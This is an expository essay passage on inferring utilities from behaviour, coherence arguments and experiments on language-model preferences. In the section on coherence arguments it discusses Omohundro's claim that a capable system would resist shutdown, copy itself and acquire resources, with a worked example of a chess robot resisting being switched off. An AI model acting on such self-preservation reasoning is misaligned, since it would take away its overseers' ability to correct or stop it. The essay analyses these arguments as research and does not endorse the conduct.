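The proof assumes nothing about the agent. A man who spends the afternoon walking into a wall maximises a utility function that gives 1 to doing so. The proof also works for an agent that responds to events it can't foresee. In that case, the function gives 1 to every history in which the agent always acts as it would given what had happened so far, so the agent gets 1 however events turn out.

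Agents that choose partly at random need a different function. Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science, estimates an agent's utilities from its behaviour. Researchers in this field call the utility of a single step a reward, and often assume that the agent takes each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of that action's value. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that we can then fit any behaviour by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. Suppose an agent picks tea 80% of the time and coffee 20% of the time. With rewards of log 0.8 and log 0.2, the predicted probability of tea is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2), or 80%. The fit is perfect only because we copied the agent's behaviour into the rewards. These rewards also make every future situation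 worth log(0.8 + 0.2) = 0, so they describe an agent with no reason to plan ahead, even if the real agent plans.

An estimation method may not reveal that an agent doesn't follow the assumed decision model. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), the fitted reward is still well defined in that case, but it need not be the agent's actual reward.

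McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove a similar result for goals and beliefs together. In their framework, an observer interprets a system by describing an environment the system might believe it is in and an event that would count as success there. The interpretation is permissible if the system's behaviour maximises the probability of success in that environment. Every system has at least one permissible interpretation, such as one in which success is certain whatever the system does. If the system has unlimited memory, an interpretation can single out its behaviour only if that behaviour is deterministic. When tossing a coin to choose between left and right is optimal, always going left is just as good, so nobody could infer the coin toss from the interpretation.

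### When two outcomes count as the same

A trader starts with an apple. He pays a penny to swap it for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. He has lost three pence and, like the agent in the money pump, seems to have cyclic preferences.

Now suppose we distinguish outcomes by when he has each food. We give a utility of 1 to having a banana after the first trade, a carrot after the second and an apple after the third, and 0 to having anything else at those times. If losing a penny lowers his utility by much less than 1, every trade increases his utility. His preferences no longer form a cycle, because an apple at the start and an apple after the third trade are now different outcomes. Nobody has exploited him either, since he paid three pence in total to have each food when he wanted it.

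This second description might be correct. Perhaps he likes a banana for breakfast, a carrot for lunch and an apple in the afternoon. We could check by offering him the same trades tomorrow, or by giving him a carrot at breakfast and seeing whether he pays to swap it for a banana. But if we include the full date in each outcome, no outcome comes up twice, and no choice we observe can conflict with an earlier one. Whether an agent can violate the axioms at all therefore depends on how we distinguish outcomes.

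In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome discusses a man called Maurice. Maurice chooses Rome over mountaineering because mountains frighten him, home over Rome because sightseeing bores him, and mountaineering over home because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. He can deny that these preferences form a cycle by saying that staying at home after turning down Rome is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down mountaineering.

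Broome proposes that we count two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice's preferences are coherent if it is reasonable to care about cowardice, because his two ways of staying at home are then different outcomes. Otherwise they are the same outcome and he violates transitivity. Sen's dinner guest is presumably coherent, because it is reasonable to mind taking the largest apple in the bowl. The trader's dates would make outcomes different only if he had some reason to want the foods in that order.

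This proposal gives the axioms content, but we have to decide which preferences are rational before we can ask whether somebody's preferences are coherent. It therefore works better as a norm than as an explanation. To explain Maurice's choices, we need to know what he cares about, reasonable or not. We can't find this out just by offering him the two ways of staying at home, because he can't turn down both Rome and the mountains in one choice between two options. We would need other evidence, such as whether he still chooses the mountains when nobody will hear about it.

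### Afriat's test

Economists usually avoid this problem by fixing the outcomes in advance. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat published a way to test whether a shopper maximises a utility function that depends only on quantities of goods and rises with each of them. Suppose a shopper buys bread and cheese on two trips:

| | Price of bread | Price of cheese | She buys | Cost | Cost of the other trip's bundle |
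|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trip | 1 | 2 | 2 bread, 4 cheese | 10 | 8 |
| Second trip | 2 | 1 | 4 bread, 2 cheese | 10 | 8 |

On the first trip, she could have bought 4 bread and 2 cheese for 8 and spent the remaining 2 on a little more of both, but she bought 2 bread and 4 cheese. If she maximises a utility function that rises with both goods, 2 bread and 4 cheese must have a higher utility than 4 bread and 2 cheese. On the second trip, she did not buy 2 bread and 4 cheese even though it would have cost only 8, so by the same reasoning it must have the lower utility, and no function can satisfy both conditions.

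Afriat proved that if a record of purchases contains no cycles like this, of two purchases or more, some utility function that rises with every good fits the whole record. Purchases therefore refute the claim that a shopper maximises such a function exactly when they contain such a cycle.

The shopper could still reply that her children were at home on the second trip and don't like cheese. The test can't distinguish someone who fails to maximise from someone whose tastes have changed. Without the assumption that more is better, a function that gave every bundle the same utility would also fit any purchases.

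### How often random choices pass

A test of transitivity can rule out some behaviour and still be weak. Suppose an agent chooses between each pair of options by tossing a fair coin. Three options make three pairs, so there are eight possible patterns of choice. Six of these match a ranking of the options and two are cycles, so the agent's choices will be transitive 75% of the time. With n options, there are n! possible rankings and 2^(n(n − 1)/2) possible patterns of choice, so the probability of transitive choices is n!/2^(n(n − 1)/2).

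| Options | Pairs | Patterns of choice | Rankings | Chance that random choices are transitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | about 12% |

We learn very little from an agent that chooses transitively among three options, because random choices would often be transitive too. With ten options, random choices would be transitive only about once in ten million attempts, so transitivity would practically rule out coin tossing. It still wouldn't rule out every shallow rule, since an agent that always picks the option that comes first alphabetically has perfectly transitive preferences.

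Afriat's test is also weak with only two purchases. Suppose the shopper picks at random on each trip from the combinations that cost exactly 10. She fails only if she buys less than 3⅓ bread on the first trip and more than 3⅓ on the second. She could buy anything from 0 to 10 bread on the first trip and from 0 to 5 on the second, so each of these has a one-in-three chance, and she fails one time in nine. If prices had stayed the same and she had only had more to spend on the second trip, she couldn't have failed.

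### Restricting what utility may depend on

Afriat's test works because it lets utility depend only on quantities, not on dates or anything else. Similar restrictions can help us predict an agent's behaviour in new conditions. If the cheese in a maze is always on the left and a mouse always turns left, a utility function for getting cheese fits this behaviour, and so does one for turning left. The two functions predict different turns once we move the cheese to the right and let the mouse see it. We can exclude the function for turning left by requiring utility to depend only on what the mouse gets.

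Rawat and Rust explain that this problem is general. Let r(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in situation s. Choose any function h that gives a number to each situation, and define a new reward function:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × (the expected value of h in the next situation) − h(s).

Here β is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. The new function, r′, adds a bonus for arriving in a situation and takes it back when the agent leaves, so the best course of action is the same as with r, and the agent behaves the same way. But the expected value in the formula depends on where each action led when we fitted the function. If the actions later lead elsewhere, the bonuses no longer cancel, and the two functions can predict different behaviour.

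Researchers need further assumptions to choose between such functions. They sometimes fix the reward for one action in every situation, for example by assuming that doing nothing is worth zero. In a problem with ten situations and four actions, the reward function has 40 numbers, but the agent's behaviour provides only 30 independent numbers, because the probabilities of the four actions in each situation must add up to 1. Fixing ten rewards leaves 30 unknowns, which the behaviour can determine. If the ten assumed values are wrong, the function will still fit the behaviour perfectly, but its predictions about new conditions may fail. Researchers can assume less if they observe the same agent in two environments where its actions have sufficiently different effects. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that these observations determine the rewards except for an added constant.

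Restricted utility functions can predict real choices. A model of taxi drivers' routes in Pittsburgh correctly predicted nearly 80% of the held-out routes.

We also have to restrict the beliefs we attribute because, as Hempel saw, we can test claims about an agent's beliefs and goals only in combination. One solution is to assume that the agent's beliefs match the facts. Another is to fix the utilities and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers assumed that a server wants only to win the game. They could then infer from the players' serves how the players thought the direction of each serve would affect their chances of winning. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) analyses how much of an agent's model of the world we can infer from its behaviour. We can usually infer only part of the model, so several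 actions may remain possible when the environment changes.

### Preferring simple utility functions

Another remedy is to prefer simple utility functions. The function U in the triviality proof is about as long as a complete list of the agent's actions. We can write the goal of winning at chess in one line, and together with the rules of the game, it predicts many of a strong program's moves in positions nobody has seen before. A list of those moves would be enormous. For a rock, "it stays where it is" is already a short description, so we gain nothing by adding that the rock wants to stay there.

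If we accept only utility functions that are much shorter than the behaviour they describe, the claim that an agent maximises utility can be false. But this doesn't help with the mouse, because "turn left" is at least as simple as "get cheese". Simplicity also depends on the language we use. In a language with a single word for "a banana after the first trade, then a carrot, then an apple", the trader's dated utilities would be simple.

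### Scoring goal-based models against their rivals

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score a utility function by how much better it predicts an agent's behaviour than random guessing does. In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. We want to test the hypothesis that it is trying to get the cheese. To allow for mistakes, we consider noisy maximisers at every level of competence and keep the one that predicts the mouse best, which here goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. We take the average logarithm of the probability that this model gives to the mouse's moves, and subtract the same average for a random guess:

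(0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2) − log 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because under this measure reliably minimising a function is as goal-directed as maximising it.

The triviality result applies again if we measure goal-directedness towards the agent's own actions, because every deterministic agent then gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the researcher consider only variables other than actions, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. If the researcher leaves out what the agent is really pursuing, the score will be misleadingly low.

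They tried the measure on agents that had to cross a small grid to reach a goal region. They widened the region from one square to four, using an optimal agent each time. The score for the true goal fell as the task became easier, because more ways of behaving would have succeeded. But the score for the utility function that best fitted the agent's behaviour stayed higher. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewarded only those squares fitted it very well. This function was narrower than the agent's real goal, and it could have misled anyone trying to predict what the agent would do if something blocked those squares.

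Random guessing is also a weak baseline. A mouse that always walks towards the stronger smell, with no idea of what it will find, would score as well as one that wants cheese. An earlier test by Laurent Orseau and colleagues (2018) uses a better baseline. It estimates the probability that a system is an "agent" that pursues a goal rather than a mere "device", and gives simpler utility functions a higher prior probability. Xu and Rivera (2024) point out in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* that Orseau's group tried the test only in small grid worlds.

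Xu and Rivera start from the fact that some behaviour is optimal for many more reward functions than other behaviour. A policy specifies what an agent does in every situation. To score a policy, they take the probability of getting it by drawing a reward function at random and finding a near-optimal policy for that function. They divide this by the probability of drawing the policy itself at random.

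For example, suppose an agent can go left into a room, or right into a hall that leads to three more rooms. A policy specifies which way to go and which room to enter from the hall, so there are six policies, and a random draw picks each with probability 1/6. If the four rooms have random rewards, each has a 1/4 chance of being the best. A policy of going right and entering a particular room is therefore optimal with probability 1/4, and scores (1/4)/(1/6) = 1.5. A policy of going left is optimal with probability 1/12, because the left room must be the best of the four and the room the policy would choose from the hall must be the best of the other three, so it scores (1/12)/(1/6) = 0.5.

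In randomly generated problems with ten situations and four actions, Xu and Rivera likewise found that policies tended to score higher if they kept more situations within reach and stayed in the same situation less often. The score is a questionable measure of having a goal, because an agent that goes left because the only thing it wants is in the room on the left scores 0.5, no matter what obstacles it would overcome to get there.

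They also fine-tuned copies of Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on answers to maths problems. Some copies learned from every token (a word or part of one) in an answer, and others from just one or ten random tokens. A classifier could distinguish these copies by their internal activity, even on a different set of maths problems. This is evidence that the classifier can detect how researchers trained a model, but it doesn't show that any of the models had goals.

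### Separating goals from planning errors

Most of these methods assume that an agent is at least fairly good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes the agent's biases and mistakes. Any reward function can then fit any behaviour, because we can pick a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is.

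Henry puts on galoshes when the streets are slushy. He may want dry feet and plan well, or he may want wet feet and always pick the worst way to get them. We can't settle this by watching him in more situations, because the two hypotheses agree about everything he would ever do. Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even if we know how he would act in every possible situation.

The second hypothesis seems absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann prove that it is at most slightly more complicated than the first, so we can't reject it for being too complex. To get the second from the first, we reverse the sign of the reward function and make the planner reverse it back. This takes only a few extra symbols in any ordinary programming language.

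Three other hypotheses are simple too:

- Henry wants nothing, and his planner just produces his behaviour.
- Henry gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever he in fact does, and his planner picks the action with the largest immediate reward.
- Henry gets a reward of −1 for doing whatever he in fact does, and his planner picks the action with the smallest immediate reward.

Any hypothesis that fits Henry's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it. These three contain almost nothing else, so they are close to the simplest possible. A realistic account would probably be longer, because it would also have to specify which of his actions are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. For example, it might have to include that irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay, and seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine.

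Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that realistic accounts are more complicated. They support this by noting that people from different cultures, and even the same person at different times, disagree about what is irrational. If they are right, which is plausible, a description of Henry's mistakes contains information that we can't get from his behaviour. The result about reversed goals doesn't depend on this conjecture, and is enough to show that we can't use simplicity to determine whether Henry wants dry feet.

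They also considered changing the definition of simplicity. Counting the time a computer would need to run each hypothesis doesn't remove all the trivial ones. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complicated rules out the three trivial hypotheses above, but we can build others by using one trivial hypothesis for some situations and another for the rest.

The difference between the two hypotheses doesn't matter if we only want to predict what Henry does. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that no data can change the relative probability of two theories that always make the same predictions. The difference does matter if we want to explain his behaviour or help him. Someone who accepted the first hypothesis would hand him his galoshes, while someone who accepted the second would hide them.

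To choose between the hypotheses, we need what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and often agree on them. Afriat's assumption that more is better is one example. Without it, a shopper who passes his test might hate bread and cheese but be very bad at avoiding them.

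Inverse reinforcement learning commonly assumes that the agent is a noisy maximiser, which excludes the Henry who always does the opposite of what he wants. But *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarises proofs that a wrong model of how goals lead to behaviour almost always gives the wrong goals. When actions can vary continuously, even a tiny error in the model can cause a huge error in the inferred rewards.

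Schwarzer and colleagues suggest training a program to infer goals from behaviour, using examples from people whose goals we already know. If we ask people to keep their feet dry and they put on galoshes, we learn that galoshes indicate that goal, without assuming that people plan well. In simulated robot tasks, their program inferred rewards from very poor demonstrations about as accurately as those demonstrations allowed. The method relies on new behaviour being produced in the same way as the examples. We also need another way to establish the goals in the examples, such as setting the task ourselves.

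We could also look at how the agent makes its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one possible pair of cards would beat her hand, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want his money and think, given the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, given his confidence, that he has the winning cards. If we could read her decision procedure, we could check whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is high, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is low. But we would first have to know which part of the procedure represents her chance of winning. Alice's brain has no labelled variables, and even in a computer program, a variable called "chance of winning" may stand for something else.

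## The argument that training will make AI systems coherent

Several writers think we can predict something about how a future AI system will choose, even though nobody can inspect its decision procedure yet, because the process that creates it will remove incoherent preferences. They argue that agents that violate the coherence axioms are exploitable, and that highly capable systems won't be exploitable. If both premises are true, highly capable systems will satisfy the axioms and therefore act as if they maximised expected utility.

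If this argument works, it would fill a gap in Hempel's account of action. To explain why Henry put on galoshes, Hempel needed to know that Henry was rational that morning, and he had no good way to tell in advance. The argument would let us expect any sufficiently capable system to be rational in the relevant sense before we have seen it choose anything.

In a talk on the website of his company, Self-Aware Systems (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that as an AI system improves itself, it will remove the irrationalities that expose it to loss, until it behaves like the rational agent of economics. He argued that this holds whether the system starts out as a neural network, an evolutionary algorithm or a theorem prover. Omohundro (2008) concluded from this that, without special precautions, even a chess-playing robot would resist shutdown, copy itself onto other machines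 and acquire resources, although nobody had programmed it to.

More recent versions of the argument rely less on systems that rewrite themselves. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, suggests that competition may select for systems that behave as if they maximise something, even if nobody designed them that way.

### A series of trades that loses three apples

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, defends the first premise in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). In one of his examples, Alice makes three trades:

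| | Apples | Oranges |
|---|---|---|
| Alice starts with | 8 | 1 |
| She gives 8 apples for 2 oranges | 0 | 3 |
| She gives 1 orange for 2 apples | 2 | 2 |
| She gives 1 orange for 3 apples | 5 | 1 |

She would have three more apples if she had refused every trade. If she made each trade because she preferred the result, then 5 apples and an orange must have a higher utility for her than 8 apples and an orange. No utility function that rises with the number of apples can fit those preferences.

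Incoherent choices can waste money even when nobody is trying to exploit them. Yudkowsky also imagines Robert, a hospital administrator, who can spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one child, $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three people, or $10,000 on hygiene training that saves about 100. If Robert pays for the transplant and turns down the other two, he pays far more for one life than he was willing to pay for others, and he saves one person when he could have saved about 103 for $110,000.

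This is a waste only if Robert wants to save as many lives as possible. Yudkowsky says that coherence doesn't determine what Robert wants. Robert might, for example, value a child's life more than an old person's, as long as he does so consistently.

### Whether every axiom has a money pump

The first premise requires an exploitation argument for each axiom. Cyclic preferences are easy to exploit, as the tea drinker example shows. Violations of independence can be costly too. Suppose Omar prefers a guaranteed weekend in Brighton to an 80% chance of a week in Rome, but prefers a 40% chance of Rome to a 50% chance of Brighton. He holds a ticket in a draw with a 50% chance of winning the Brighton weekend. Before the draw, he pays a penny to change the prize to an 80% chance of Rome, because that gives him a 40% chance of Rome overall. If he wins the draw, he pays another penny to change the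 prize back to Brighton, so he has spent two pence on a prize he could have had for nothing. If he loses, he has still spent the first penny.

Omar could avoid this loss by foreseeing the second swap and refusing the first. Philosophers have designed more elaborate money pumps for agents that plan ahead.

Nobody has found a money pump for continuity. Someone who would never accept a risk of death for money will pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of death, or a one-in-a-billion risk. Even the second payment buys a slightly lower risk, so it isn't a sure loss.

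A highly capable AI system might have preferences like this. If it counts the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, it will pay a fixed sum to reduce even a tiny chance of it. This doesn't make the system easy to exploit. If a stranger asks for £100 to prevent infinite suffering, the system may conclude that he is probably lying, or that spending the £100 on something else would reduce the risk more.

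Defenders of the argument could give up continuity, since some formal models of agents don't require it. An agent in such a model might compare options by the risk of death first, and by money only when the risks are equal. But fewer axioms rule out less behaviour, so we would learn less about what the system will do. It seems more promising to keep continuity as a simplifying assumption, as long as we remember that we didn't derive it from exploitability.

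### Agents with incomplete preferences

Completeness is a bigger problem. An agent that is indifferent between two pots of $10 will choose whichever one gets an extra dollar. But someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may still have none when the egg comes with an extra dollar. She has a gap in her preferences rather than indifference, and completeness rules out such gaps. Even a behaviourist can detect the gap by adding the dollar and seeing whether her choice changes.

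Suppose she owns the egg. She swaps it for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg minus a dollar. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she has lost a dollar.

Her preferences didn't force her to make these swaps, though. She can protect herself by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg for the album, this rule stops her from accepting the egg minus a dollar.

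If her strict preferences are transitive and she knows which trades are coming, this rule never makes her act against a preference. Suppose she has given up A for B, and the rule now stops her from swapping B for C because C is worse than A. This would go against her preferences only if she preferred C to B. But then, by transitivity, B would also be worse than A. She would have known that giving up A could only leave her with something worse, so she wouldn't have done it. If she doesn't know which trades are coming, she may lose out, but we can blame that on her ignorance instead of her preferences.

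So an agent can avoid sure losses even though no utility function represents its preferences. The philosopher Elliot Thornley proposed using incomplete preferences to help with the problem of building AI systems that let people shut them down. John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that such preferences would be unstable. They imagine that they have to share a pizza and assign these utilities to the toppings:

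| | Sausage | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| John | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Someone occasionally offers John and David a random topping in place of the one they have, and they accept only if both prefer it. They therefore never switch from mushroom to anchovy, which John would veto, or from anchovy to pepperoni, which David would veto. But they both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

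They can do better by signing a contract before the offers arrive. John gives up his veto with one probability and David gives up his with another, chosen so that they get anchovy exactly as often as before. As a result, they sometimes get pepperoni when they would have had mushroom. If this happens 6% of the time, each of them gains 0.06 in expected utility. If both give up their vetoes, the pair has a complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with preferences like these has an incentive to complete them.

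They present this as a sketch, and they acknowledge that the pair in their model look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. This weakens the argument considerably. An agent with no preference between mushroom and anchovy can switch from one to the other without acting against any preference. If it looks ahead, it can accept anchovy in the hope of getting pepperoni later, without a contract. John and David lose out because they refuse every swap that isn't a clear improvement, not because of the preference gap itself. An agent with incomplete preferences also may not contain two parties who could sign a contract. Even if it does, contracts can be expensive, and bargaining can fail if each side hides what it wants.

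Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* sets out a more general rule that lets agents with incomplete preferences avoid choices that foreseeably leave them worse off. One reader objected that the rule merely moves the problem to the start, since the agent settles at once on what its choices would otherwise have pushed it towards. This objection has some merit. If the owner of the egg swaps it for the album and keeps the album, we can describe her as maximising a utility function that ranks the album higher. But this function may not predict what she does tomorrow, when she could just as well keep the egg.

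### Whether capable systems would avoid exploitation

The second premise is that highly capable systems won't be exploitable. Developers work hard to make AI systems more capable, keep the best ones, and increasingly use AI to improve AI. If exploitable preferences make a system less capable, this effort should make systems less exploitable, though it may never make them completely immune.

Companies also face intense competition, and many of their boards still decide by majority vote. A board can therefore have cyclic preferences, like the committee that voted on a park, a library and a swimming pool. Presumably either few people manage to exploit such cycles, or voting has advantages that outweigh the losses. A democracy's choices can also form a cycle when one government replaces another, and many democracies do well anyway.

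Immunity to money pumps is also of limited use. To exploit a system's preferences, someone has to know what they are, want to exploit them and have the right things to trade. Anyone in this position could often use fraud, threats or better information instead, and these also work on coherent agents. For example, an investor with coherent preferences can still lose money to someone who knows more about the shares.

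Making a system fully immune takes a lot of effort, which developers could instead spend teaching it about shares. If the system describes the world in detail, finding the action with the greatest expected utility can also take an impossible amount of computation.

A system that designs its own successor may have a further reason to leave its preferences incoherent. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. To give its successor transitive preferences, it has to change at least one of these, for example by making the successor prefer A to C. The successor might then pay £100 to get A instead of C, which the designer would see as paying to make things worse.

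AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists conditions under which the threat of exploitation would lead an agent to reform itself. The agent has to detect the inconsistency, face a large enough risk of loss, be able to change its preferences, and draw the right conclusion. An agent that has paid to trade in a circle could instead conclude that losing the money was good, because every trade was good.

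These considerations make it doubtful that capable systems will be fully immune to exploitation. They matter less for the kind of waste in Robert's hospital, because that waste doesn't depend on an exploiter. A system that spends its time or money inconsistently will do worse at its ordinary tasks, so training is likely to reduce this kind of incoherence. It is therefore reasonable to expect training to push systems towards coherence, especially in situations that are common or where somebody is likely to exploit them.

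Yudkowsky similarly concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but suggests that a system much more intelligent than us may still look coherent to us because we won't be able to spot its remaining mistakes. This is plausible for mistakes that leave the system worse off. But other AI systems might spot mistakes that we can't.

Developers could also train for coherence directly. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes penalising a model by the amount that someone could win from it for certain. Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 60% and no rain a probability of 50%. A bettor can sell it one ticket for 60p that pays £1 if it rains, and another for 50p that pays £1 if it doesn't. The bettor collects £1.10 and pays out £1 whatever the weather, a sure profit of 10p on two £1 bets, so the penalty is 0.05. Developers can calculate this from the model's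 own answers, without knowing whether it rained. Andrews also points out that a model that avoids all such penalties could still have terrible beliefs and goals.

### Whether coherence leads to goals

Even a perfectly coherent system may not pursue anything we would recognise as a goal, since any behaviour fits some utility function. Rohin Shah makes this objection in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. His examples include a robot that only twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A". We can't exploit either, because neither seems to want anything it could lose.

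Shah thinks such an agent could even be intelligent. It might have an accurate model of the world and know how to bring about many different outcomes, but never use this knowledge when it acts. He agrees that nobody would build one. But then our reason for predicting that AI systems will have goals is what people choose to build, not that intelligent agents must be coherent. Shah also notes that Omohundro's paper assumed from the start that an AI system has goals.

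Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that this shows only what is logically possible. Pressure towards coherence can make some kinds of behaviour more likely without ruling any out.

She adds that an agent can look coherent from the outside while its real preferences conflict. In her example, an assistant program agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a worse membership than the original $5 one. A utility function can be found to fit any set of choices, including these. But if the program actually wants its user to have both a good membership and more money, and weighs the two differently with each offer, it has a reason to change, however its behaviour looks to an observer.

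Grace expects an agent that reforms itself to end up wanting roughly what it wanted before. Suppose it treats a red ball as worth anything between 10 and 15 blue ones. It may buy a red ball for 15 blue balls and sell it for 10, losing 5. It will probably settle on a value in between, such as 12, and get more balls as a result. It is much less likely to start wanting to twitch or to ride a dolphin. So she thinks agents will usually become more goal-directed as they become more coherent.

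Grace accepts that we don't know how strong this pressure is. People still make the choices in the Allais paradox, despite hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. She also accepts that the pressure may not apply to a system that has nothing like preferences.

Her reply refutes the view that coherence is irrelevant to what AI systems will do. But it depends on the mentalist reading, because the pressure acts on preferences inside the system, which might conflict even when its behaviour fits a utility function. It also doesn't explain where goals come from, since the agent in her example ends up pursuing balls because it already wanted them.

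### What selection explains

If most AI systems choose fairly coherently after training, whether that pattern explains any one system's choices depends on how the pattern arose.

If customers abandon exploitable AI systems, that explains why the systems still in use are mostly coherent, but not how any of them came to be coherent. Competition between finished systems resembles auditions for a choir that accepts only people who can read music. The auditions explain why the choir contains only people who can read music, but not why Maria, one of its members, can. Her piano lessons might explain that.

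Training is more like Maria's piano lessons, because it changes the system itself. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever it pays for a series of trades that leaves it with what it started with, and the model stops making them. If it would have continued without the penalties, the penalties help to explain why it stopped. This explanation passes the what-if test, even if nobody knows what changed inside the model.

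The penalties explain much less about a particular choice. A model that has stopped trading tea, coffee and water in a circle may rank the three drinks in any of six orders, and the penalties don't favour one over another. So to explain why the model picked tea, we would have to mention something other than the penalties, such as the text it learned from or the answers its developers rewarded.

The penalties also don't show how the model makes its choices. It may store a utility for each drink and pick the highest. It may have incomplete preferences and refuse anything worse than an option it has turned down. Or it may just recognise the kinds of circular trade used in training. Any of these mechanisms could avoid the penalties, but they would lead to different behaviour if someone slightly improved an option or disguised a circular trade.

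Omohundro's forecast about the chess-playing robot also depends on much more than coherence, because the robot can be equally coherent whether or not its goals lead it to resist being switched off. Suppose its utility is the total number of games it ever wins, and it expects to win ten a day. If its owner plans to switch it off for a year, it stands to lose 3,650 wins, so it has a reason to resist if it understands what the switch does and can stop the owner without losing as many wins in the process. If it cares only about winning the current game, it has no reason to resist once that game is over. If it cares most about doing what its owner asks, it will let the owner switch it off even in the middle of a game.

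To predict what a system will do, then, we also need to know how much it values each outcome, whether it cares about outcomes only now or indefinitely, and what it believes its actions will achieve. Knowing what its developers rewarded isn't enough because, as Levine points out, systems trained to maximise a reward often don't adopt that reward as their goal, especially in conditions that differ from training. He writes that a theory that could predict an agent's utility function from its training would be an important advance in AI safety.

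## Experiments on whether language models choose coherently

Davidson found that answering his questions changed how people answered later ones. Language models are easier to test, because a researcher can ask a model the same question thousands of times, each in a new conversation so that no answer affects the next. Researchers have done this to find out how coherent the choices of trained models already are.

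### From paired choices to fitted utilities

Most of these experiments resemble the one that Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Utility Engineering*:

1. The researchers write short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%.
2. They show a model two outcomes, labelled A and B, and ask which it would prefer. The model has to answer with a single letter.
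3. They ask the same question ten times, then swap the two outcomes and ask again, because some models favour whichever option comes first.
4. They look for utilities that fit how often the model chose each outcome.
5. They count cycles and check whether the utilities predict held-out choices.

Language models answer partly at random, so a model might choose a horse over a kayak seven times out of ten. An ordinary utility function can't fit this, because it implies that the model always chooses the horse. The researchers therefore use a random-utility model, in which the utility of an outcome varies around an average each time the model chooses. Mazeika and colleagues assume that it follows a bell curve with average μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

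P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Suppose the fitted averages are 1.0 for a horse, 0.4 for a kayak and −0.2 for a parrot, and each variance is 0.5. The horse and the kayak are 0.6 apart, and the square root of their summed variances is 1, so the model should choose the horse Φ(0.6), or 73%, of the time. It should choose the kayak over the parrot equally often, and the horse over the parrot 88% of the time. If the researchers left the horse and parrot pair out of the fit, they can check the 88% prediction against the model's actual choices.

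A model with a single ranking will still produce some cycles by chance. The table shows how often this happens if we ask about each pair once:

| | Horse over kayak | Kayak over parrot | Horse over parrot | Chance of a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities as above | 73% | 73% | 88% | 13% |
| Same ranking, gaps twice as large | 88% | 88% | 99% | 2% |
| Coin tosses | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Doubling the gaps removes most of the cycles without changing the ranking. So if one model produces fewer cycles than another, it may just be more decisive. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), an experiment on preferences between films, allows for this by comparing each model's cycles with those produced by coin tosses and by choices simulated from the model's own fitted utilities.

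### Coherence and capability in *Utility Engineering*

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models on 500 outcomes. These outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so they started with a random selection and then concentrated on pairs whose outcomes had similar fitted utilities and had appeared in few earlier comparisons.

Models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge produced far fewer cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle. The fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices more accurately in larger models. With this many outcomes, choosing by coin toss would almost never produce such a consistent ranking.

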